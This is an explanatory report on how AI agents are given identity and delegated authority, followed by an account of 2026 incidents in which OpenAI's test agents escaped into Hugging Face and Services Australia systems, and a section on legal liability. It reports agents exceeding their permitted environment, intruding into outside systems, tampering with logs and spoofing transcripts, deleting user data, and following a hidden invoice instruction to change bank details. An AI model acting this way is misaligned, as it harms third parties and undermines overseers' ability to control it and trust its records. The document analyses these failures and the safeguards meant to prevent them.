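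*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that giving agents personal or company logins has quickly become common. An agent with Maria's login can do everything she can, and the company cannot shut it out without changing her password. A long-lived key is little better, because anyone who finds it can use it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

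*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead act under explicit delegation. This is hardest for agents that click through websites as a person would, because the website has almost no way to tell them from human users.

### A token with two names

The usual way to delegate is OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

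1. The company registers the agent under its own name. Maria signs in and agrees that it may read invoices and make payments for her.
2. An authorisation server, the company's central issuer of permissions, gives the agent a token that lasts 15 minutes. The server signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. The agent sends the token with every request, and the finance system checks it every time.
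4. The finance system logs the request under both names, along with the result.

The main fields of the token might look like this.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | maria.lopez | The subject, whose authority the agent is using |
| act | invoice-agent | The actor, which is making the request |
| aud | finance-system | The audience, the only system that should accept the token |
| scope | invoices:read payments:create | What the agent may do |
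| exp | 1793614500 | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 2 November 2026 |

At 10:04 the agent asks the finance system to pay a $4,800 invoice. The signature is valid, the token has 11 minutes left, and its scope includes making payments. The system also checks that Maria herself may pay this supplier, since she cannot delegate authority she lacks. It makes the payment and logs it as the work of invoice-agent on behalf of maria.lopez.

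Two minutes later the agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank account, and tries to comply. The token is still genuine and unexpired, but its scope doesn't cover supplier records, so the system rejects the change. The log also records the rejection, which gives security staff a reason to look at the invoice.

This token would not stop an $8,000 payment, because ordinary OAuth scopes specify kinds of action but not amounts. Either the finance system has to enforce the $5,000 limit itself, or the company can use Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions. South recommends keeping such rules in a central service that every application consults, so that security staff can change them in one place.

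A credential with a short lifetime can still allow large losses. At 200 actions an hour, an agent can make 50 payments in 15 minutes. At $5,000 each, that is $250,000, more than the agent's daily limit. South therefore suggests also capping the number of times an agent can use a credential. A token good for 20 payments would limit the loss to $100,000.

The two names in the log are reliable only if the key that signs the tokens is secure, because anyone who holds that key can put any employee's name in a token. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST cites, in which foreign intruders forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The theft of a single token is less serious than the theft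 of a signing key, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession often stops a thief from using the token by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a matching secret key.

### When an agent delegates to other agents

An agent may split its task among sub-agents, each with its own token. Under the containment rule, an agent must pass on only permissions it holds, so no agent in the chain can receive more than Maria originally granted. The invoice agent can let a sub-agent read invoices but not edit supplier records, because it doesn't have permission to edit them itself. The same rule should apply to expiry times and payment limits.

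There are two main ways to enforce this. With token exchange, the invoice agent requests a narrower token for the sub-agent from the authorisation server. The server can refuse the request and records the tokens it issues, but each request takes time. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent adds restrictions to its own token without contacting a server. The cryptography prevents later holders from removing those restrictions, but there may be no central record of the new token.

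When an agent passes on work, it can also disclose information. In their survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it elsewhere. If the invoice agent sends a German invoice to an outside translation service, it also sends the supplier's prices outside the company. Maria's grant may not have covered that, even though the service got no access to the bank.

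The containment rule does not limit the number of agents. If each agent may create five others, Maria's invoice agent could have five sub-agents after one step, 30 after two and 155 after three, all properly authorised. A limit on the depth of delegation prevents this. The grant could carry a counter that falls by one at each delegation. A grant with a depth of one would let the invoice agent create sub-agents that cannot create their own. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the identity company ChainIT, includes a rule on further delegation in every grant to an agent.

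Suppose Maria cancels the grant at 10:05. The authorisation server can refuse new tokens immediately, but any service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting old ones. If no sub-agent's token can outlast the token it came from, the whole chain stops by 10:15, when the original token expires. Without that rule, a server that failed to look up the original grant could issue a sub-agent a new 15-minute token at 10:14, and that sub-agent's helper another at 10:28. The helper could then keep working until 10:43, 38 minutes after Maria cancelled.

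South considers revoking access down a delegation chain a largely unsolved problem, particularly for tokens that agents narrow without contacting the server. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a server notify other services as soon as it withdraws access, but only services that have adopted the framework will respond. The company should also delete the registration of an agent it no longer trusts, because the agent might otherwise obtain new credentials.

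Revocation is more complicated when two teams share a sub-agent. If the purchasing department has separately authorised the same translation agent, cancelling Maria's grant should end only the access that came from her. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of permission supports it. No revocation system can recall a payment the bank has already made, or erase a copy of the supplier list that a sub-agent has saved elsewhere.

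### Two agents and one $10,000 limit

Late one afternoon, the invoice agent has $10,000 left of its $200,000 daily limit. It divides the remaining invoices between two sub-agents, A and B, and gives each a $10,000 limit. This obeys the containment rule, since neither limit exceeds the invoice agent's own. Each sub-agent then pays $7,000 of invoices, so together they spend $14,000, which is $4,000 more than the invoice agent had left.

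A limit written into each token cannot prevent this, because a token does not change after the server issues it. Sub-agent B's token will still show a limit of $10,000 after sub-agent A has spent most of the money. The company needs a shared running balance, and the agents have to reserve money from it before they pay. If they only check the balance, two agents checking at nearly the same moment could both commit the same money.

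| Step | Look at the total, then pay | Reserve, then pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees $10,000 left | A reserves $7,000, leaving $3,000 |
| 2 | B also sees $10,000 left | B asks for $7,000 and the system refuses |
| 3 | A pays $7,000 | A pays $7,000 |
| 4 | B pays $7,000 | B pays up to $3,000 of invoices and holds the rest |
| Total paid | $14,000 | No more than $10,000 |

The reservation must be atomic, meaning that the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. Blackburn and colleagues build this into their proposal, and note that two simultaneous requests can defeat spending limits for people in the same way. Zhou and Zhang report that another system, Bounded Agents, tracks shared budgets but that its guarantee depends on the system deciding on one request at a time, which a company adopting it has to ensure.

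If the bank's reply to a payment never arrives, the system should keep the $7,000 reserved until someone finds out whether the money left the account. Releasing it early would let another agent spend it again.

A simpler method is to give each sub-agent a separate $5,000 budget. Together, the two can then never spend more than $10,000, even without a shared total. This is less flexible, because sub-agent A could pay only $5,000 of its $7,000 in invoices even if sub-agent B had nothing to pay. For a company with two or three sub-agents, having less that can go wrong is probably worth the lost flexibility.

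### Three proposals for going further

OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are established standards that a company can use now. South finds that they work well when an agent and its tools all belong to one organisation and the agent works while its user is present. The invoice agent mostly fits that description. The standards work less well when agents operate across companies, run long after the user has left, or create other agents. No popular protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team. If the invoice agent answers questions in the finance department's chat, a token with one person's name is not enough, because a junior clerk and the finance director may be entitled to see different records.

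Most of South's recommendations extend existing standards, and some rely on drafts. One draft specifies how OAuth should record that an agent is acting for a user. Another extends SCIM, a standard companies use to create and remove staff accounts automatically, to handle agents in the same way.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei, argues that a token is too static to record delegation. It treats delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks at every request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while it is running inside the company's network. The system stores permissions as a graph of links between people, agents and resources. An agent might be linked to Maria, with conditions attached, while Maria is linked to the accounts payable group, which is linked to the payment account. The system permits a request only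 if the links lead from the agent to the account and every condition holds at that moment.

The method is called compositional because it adds these links on top of a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. An agent must therefore satisfy both the old rules and the new ones. In principle, the links also make revocation easier, since removing the one between Maria and the agent cuts off everything that depended on it.

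Blackburn and colleagues start by asking whether Maria had the authority to delegate. Suppose the company lowered her payment limit on Monday, but the agent is still using a grant she made the previous week. The agent's signature is valid, but it doesn't show what Maria may approve today. They propose a versioned record of organisational authority that states who may act, in what role, up to what limits, for how long and with how many approvals. Each version stays on file, so an auditor can find the rules that applied on the day of a payment.

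When a payment needs a person's approval, the proposed system ties that approval to a code calculated from the payer, payee, amount and other details. If anyone changes the bank account after approval, the code no longer matches and the payment fails.

| Work | What it is | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| South, October 2025 | A white paper on existing and draft standards | Analysis and example uses |
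| Ibrahim and Li, June 2026 | A research prototype built on OpenFGA, an open-source permission system | Formal proofs, and tests of speed on large artificial sets of permissions |
| Blackburn and colleagues, September 2026 | A vendor's design for its own platform | A description of the design and an illustrative payment |

Of the three, only the Huawei work has published code and measurements. Its tests measure how much the extra checks slow the system down, which matters at operational speed, but they do not show whether managers would write sensible conditions or notice bad ones. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations of such systems should look at the unauthorised actions that remain possible as well as at what the agent does. For example, the invoice agent might be able to change a supplier's bank details even if it went a month without doing so.

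All these schemes must also establish which agent is making the request. A registered name does not prove that the model behind it is the one the company approved. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes adding a fingerprint of the model and another of its usual behaviour, so that a service could detect a substitute. The scheme is an academic proposal, not a standard, and its security claims rest on mathematical proofs under stated assumptions.

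### NIST's work so far

NIST has not yet published a standard for agent identity. Its February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), mainly asked for advice. Its questions included how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that neither can be denied later. The paper limited the project's first stage to agents inside organisations, where there is more control over the agents and the systems they use.

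NIST received more than 600 responses, and on 27 October it published ten design principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity traceable to whoever launched it, have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles also call for people to become involved as the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

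The project is now meant to demonstrate working systems and produce a practice guide with detailed examples. The notice for a talk on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still describes the demonstration as a planned project. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.

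A company that deploys agents before the guide appears will have to choose among the available standards itself. It can reasonably start with the August post's advice to stop sharing logins and replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

### What a valid credential leaves open

The duplicate $4,800 payment described earlier would pass every check on the token. The log would record that the agent paid the bill twice on Maria's behalf, but not why or whether anyone should have noticed.

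A credential also cannot show that Maria understood what she granted. She may have agreed to "payments:create" thinking the agent would prepare payments for her to send, and the server would issue the same token either way. South observes that people naturally give permission in ordinary language, as in "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data", and suggests using AI to translate such instructions into rules software can enforce. Maria would understand the sentence she approved, but might never read the rules the system enforced. The company could reduce the risk by showing her a few examples of actions the rules would allow and block before she agrees.

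The person in the "sub" field is not necessarily the accountable owner. Maria agreed to let the agent use her authority, but the head of accounts payable decided to deploy it and set its limits. If investigators blame whoever appears in the token, Maria will be held responsible for the department head's decisions. The company should therefore record the accountable owner in its register of agents. ChainIT's design has an entry for a responsible person or role, and the draft extension to SCIM lets a company list an agent's owners. Recording the owner matters most for an agent that runs overnight under its own authority, because its token may not contain a person's name.

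## OpenAI's agents in outside systems: who found out, who was told, what changed

Signed credentials help only when an agent presents them. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally left the environment they were permitted to use and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not intend either intrusion. Neither organisation had given the agents any authority, and neither could question OpenAI until somebody worked out whose agents they were.

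### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. When it first disclosed its role, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' safeguards to find out the most they could do. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages during the test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

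The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released their own study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents going online without permission |
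| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after the agents' activity knocks out an internal service. They rebuild the service and testing resumes. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents intrude into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation at OpenAI, which begins stopping the test |
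| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |

The May sighting came about six weeks before the intrusion, and the June alert two weeks before. Axios reports that the people who handled the alert traced it to agents using the message board. Someone on duty therefore knew at least part of what the agents were doing and had a say in whether the run continued.

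The staff who dealt with the outage in July could take a service down and rebuild it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They found and fixed a security fault, which made it look safe to start again, and within days the agents were communicating as before. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had left their router connected while they searched for a fault they could not find.

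OpenAI also had software that might have connected the evidence. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They already covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI has improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the version available in July might not have done as well.

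### Why Hugging Face disclosed first

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity and had begun to reconstruct it by the time OpenAI made contact. Hugging Face could tell the public that an AI agent had broken in, but did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know that they had broken in.

OpenAI found out almost by accident that its own agents were the intruders Hugging Face had written about. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI made the connection when, after its internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

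OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the intrusion began and disclosed it quickly, one day later. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion, so it did not have to wait for OpenAI before protecting itself, but Services Australia had not noticed.

### Almost twelve weeks to tell Australia

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, not to do a hacking test. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of a released model. It got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for health statistics, and read non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

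On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes the times from them, all in Australian Eastern Standard Time, and the delays are calculated from those times.

| Step | Began | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
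| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 12 August or earlier | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| It confirms the flaw and takes the site offline | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 15 September, 6 p.m. | Just over 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 15 September | 19 September | 4 days |

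Most reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days. They count from 18 June, the breach's date in California, to 10 September, the email's date in Australia. Measured in a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days.

OpenAI attributed the weeks-long delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same explanation to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, 26 days after the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner, even with partial information.

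OpenAI had reason to do a short check before warning anyone, but not to take four weeks. Its security team was searching billions of past runs, and the company eventually notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If it had warned each of them after a first glance, some would have spent days looking for an intrusion that never happened. The email described the weakness, listed what the model had reached and said what OpenAI had found no sign of. Services Australia needed only the first two to start searching its own records, and it had to confirm the flaw itself anyway.

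OpenAI also caused delay by sending the notice to a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Yet OpenAI had contacts at the top of the Australian government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach weeks before. That doesn't prove that Altman knew, but if he didn't, OpenAI had failed to tell its chief executive about an intrusion into a foreign government's website before he met that government's deputy prime minister.

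Services Australia also made mistakes. It rated the breach "low" in impact and did not think to involve the country's AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it by text message, reasoning that people would ask when the institute had been told. The agency's security chief also planned to seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would tell the public anything without the other's consent.

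Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So although OpenAI was slow, the agency depended on it entirely to learn of the breach.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

How OpenAI classified an incident also affected who heard about it. It handled the Hugging Face incident under an ordinary security procedure, which includes telling the victim. It classified another incident that year, involving a wiki, as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next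 Web points out that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

When an agent enters another organisation's system, the incident is both misalignment and an intrusion. A team that finds misalignment will naturally want to study it before publishing, but an intrusion has to be reported, so the system's owner needs to hear about the incident whichever team found it.

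On 16 September, six days after the email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six reports. None appeared to cover the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware suggests this is because incidents that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", under which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. It is normal in security to withhold public details until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim.

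Anthropic said on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. At the end of August it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would report any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner" after detecting it. Axios reports that Meta also admitted that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

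That would be an improvement on 29 days, but it would not speed up detection. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia three days after 12 August, the agency would still have learned of the breach 57 days after it happened. Anthropic's tests had been going wrong since April, so some of its victims may have waited about as long before anyone could tell them. A company that promises prompt notice should also say how often it searches its agents' records, because that determines the delay before detection, which is the longer of the two.

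### What OpenAI changed, and who checked

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research systems and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that by 25 September OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, and that it said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

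For the most severe alerts, staff must now also pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false. Half an hour would have been far too slow at Knight Capital, but it is short compared with the two weeks between the June alert and the intrusion. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which was the decision that went wrong in July.

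The monitors now cover all training and tests that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved at Hugging Face. Unlike approval of individual actions, monitoring a whole run can catch a plan that no single command would reveal. But it is less dependable than a block, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading and someone has to act on the alert.

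Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and noze reports that they were unpaid. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May, the alert in June, the outage and the week in which OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. The investigators could therefore examine what the agents did, but the failures by OpenAI's staff were mostly outside their brief. METR says that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

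METR has since described what a fuller inquiry would examine, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, with a quicker initial investigation to establish the basic facts.

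In September, Anthropic went further and committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could have noticed the message board in May instead of reading about it in August. Their value depends on terms that a pledge leaves open, especially whether they choose what to examine and whether they can publish without the company's consent.

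Another proposal would require a safety case before each frontier training run. A safety case is a documented argument that the run is safe, which someone else can challenge. OpenAI would have had to write down why it believed the agents could not get out. But OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, so in a safety case written in June it would probably have claimed, confidently and wrongly, that they could not. The safety case would have helped only if it also named the observations that would disprove it and required the run to stop when one occurred. One such observation is an agent reaching the internet, which OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

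The table gives the public record as it stood going into December 2026.

| Change | Status | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training of models meant for release | Carried out in August, and again in September | OpenAI's statements |
| Monitoring of tool-using training and tests | Required since August | OpenAI's statements |
| Pause within 30 minutes unless the alert is shown to be false | Expected of staff since August | OpenAI's statements |
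| Automatic shutdown for severe cases | A long-term goal | OpenAI's statements |
| Outside study of 7 to 13 July | Published on 26 August | METR and Redwood Research |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September | The companies' statements |
| Australian AI safety regulator and reporting duty | Announced on 10 November, with legislation planned for 2027 | The Australian government |

Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI is in the best position to know whether its monitors are running, but it has acknowledged that it missed warnings from its own staff. Nobody independent has yet confirmed that the evaluators are at work, so it is unclear whether the pledges are being kept.

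OpenAI has faced questions from people with the power to demand answers. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August, and the Australian committee questioned Kwon in person. That satisfies most of Bovens's definition, but the consequences have been slight. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review, including one to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. It has not published the review, so it is hard for Australians to judge how well their agencies performed.

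The planned duty to report is also less definite than some headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers have said that the new regulator will be able to penalise companies that do not report quickly. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies reporting in time should get some protection from penalties, but that the time limit is still unclear. This protection matters because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking for it, and a company that expects to be punished for what it finds may look less hard. The time limit should probably run from the first credible sign of an intrusion. If it ran from when the company finished validating the facts,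 OpenAI might have complied despite taking 29 days.

### How far this applies to an ordinary company

The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, which is unlike a company using an agent to pay invoices. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agents responsible had used an unusually large amount of computing on their reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer over records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

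OpenAI took these measurements of its own safeguards after it knew what to look for. With a hundredfold reduction, if one run in 50 went wrong without the safeguards, one in 5,000 would still go wrong with them, or two a day at a company running 10,000 tasks a day. The true rate is probably much lower, because ordinary tasks should prompt far less of this behaviour than a hacking test does, but these experiments don't measure it.

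The Medicare case is closer to everyday use, because the agent had an ordinary research task and could not get the answer from a website. The agent still lacked the usual safeguards, however. Evidence from customers' own use is thinner. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and whole databases, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The reports fit the pattern of the coding agents at Replit and PocketOS but add little evidence for it.

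One finding from the test probably does apply to the invoice agent. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concludes that agents with no acceptable way to give up looked for unacceptable ways to succeed. The invoice agent has an acceptable way to give up, because its grant requires it to hold for a person any invoice that fails the conditions. A target of clearing every invoice by Friday would work against that rule, so the company should avoid setting one.

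Almost all of the human failures could happen at other organisations, since none of them depended on the model. Any company can have one team that notices something odd, another that repairs the damage, and nobody whose job is to connect the two. The accountable owner of an agent should receive every alert about it, including alerts another team has closed, and nobody should restart the agent without the owner's agreement.

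The company should also keep records investigators can use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends retaining activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent had. The company has to store these where the agent cannot reach them. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the METR and Redwood study, reports that agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

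Most companies are also more likely to be in Services Australia's position than in OpenAI's. Someone else's agent may already have entered their systems, and their only notice may be an overnight email from a stranger. A published security address helps if someone checks the inbox every day, including weekends, and knows whom to call.

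## The Air Canada ruling and who answers in law for an agent

A parliamentary committee can embarrass a company over what its agent did, but someone who lost money needs a court or tribunal to decide who pays. Lawyers and lawmakers often cite the Air Canada decision, which concerned a website chatbot and a refund of less than C$900.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and later another back to Vancouver, and applied for the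 reduced fare within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on to their cost. Moffatt had to prove five things:

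- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The information was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada was careless in giving it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling to a customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed to the correct page on its website, but did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another.

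Air Canada also argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of the argument, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) repeats a BBC article that attributed it to the airline.

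Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. His own figures for the fares and taxes give damages of C$670.88, but he made two C$10 addition errors that each reduced Moffatt's award.

The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It is also not clearly about AI, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. The result would probably be the same if the case were better argued, but the decision offers little help with harder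 cases.

### When the software acts

Moffatt read the chatbot's answer, believed it and bought the tickets. But an agent can do harm without anyone believing what it says, so negligent misrepresentation often won't apply. The injured person will usually need to rely on contract law, ordinary negligence or product liability instead.

Contract law has dealt with automated decisions for years. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed the terms. A company whose AI agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 may therefore be bound by the order.

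Singapore's highest court considered a costlier mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a customer's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and later argued in court that they were void because of an obvious mistake. Since a program cannot know that anyone is mistaken, the court asked what its programmer had known or believed. It let the trades stand and held that Quoine had broken its contract with the customer by reversing them.

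The Quoine ruling covers programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. It may not apply to an AI agent, because nobody wrote the rule that led the agent to make a particular trade. The case also complicates the idea of a reversible action, since Quoine was able to reverse the trades but had no right to.

Another dispute is about whether an agent may act in an account at all. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed. The economists Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that neither the platform nor the user should have the final say. In their model, a platform that can veto agents discourages useful investment in them, while a user with an unrestricted right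 to delegate can leave the platform and other people with the security risks. They propose protecting access only for agents that meet verifiable standards, such as revocable permission and auditable records. While the law is unsettled, a company should check a supplier's terms before its agent logs in to the supplier's portal, because an employee's consent may not be enough.

Neither *Quoine* nor the Perplexity injunction decides who pays when an AI agent damages someone's property.

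### California removes one defence

California's governor signed AB 316 on 13 October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which that defence had succeeded, so the legislature was ruling it out in advance.

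Suppose a refrigerated warehouse in California lets an agent patch its computers. One night the agent restarts the cooling controller to install an update, the controller fails to come back on, and $40,000 of a caterer's food spoils. The warehouse cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

In a negligence claim, the caterer still has to prove that the warehouse owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the loss (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316*, 2025). The caterer might show that the warehouse had no temperature alarm, or that nobody was on call when the agent was allowed to restart equipment. The warehouse can reply that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that the agent's vendor was partly to blame, because the law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's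 fault.

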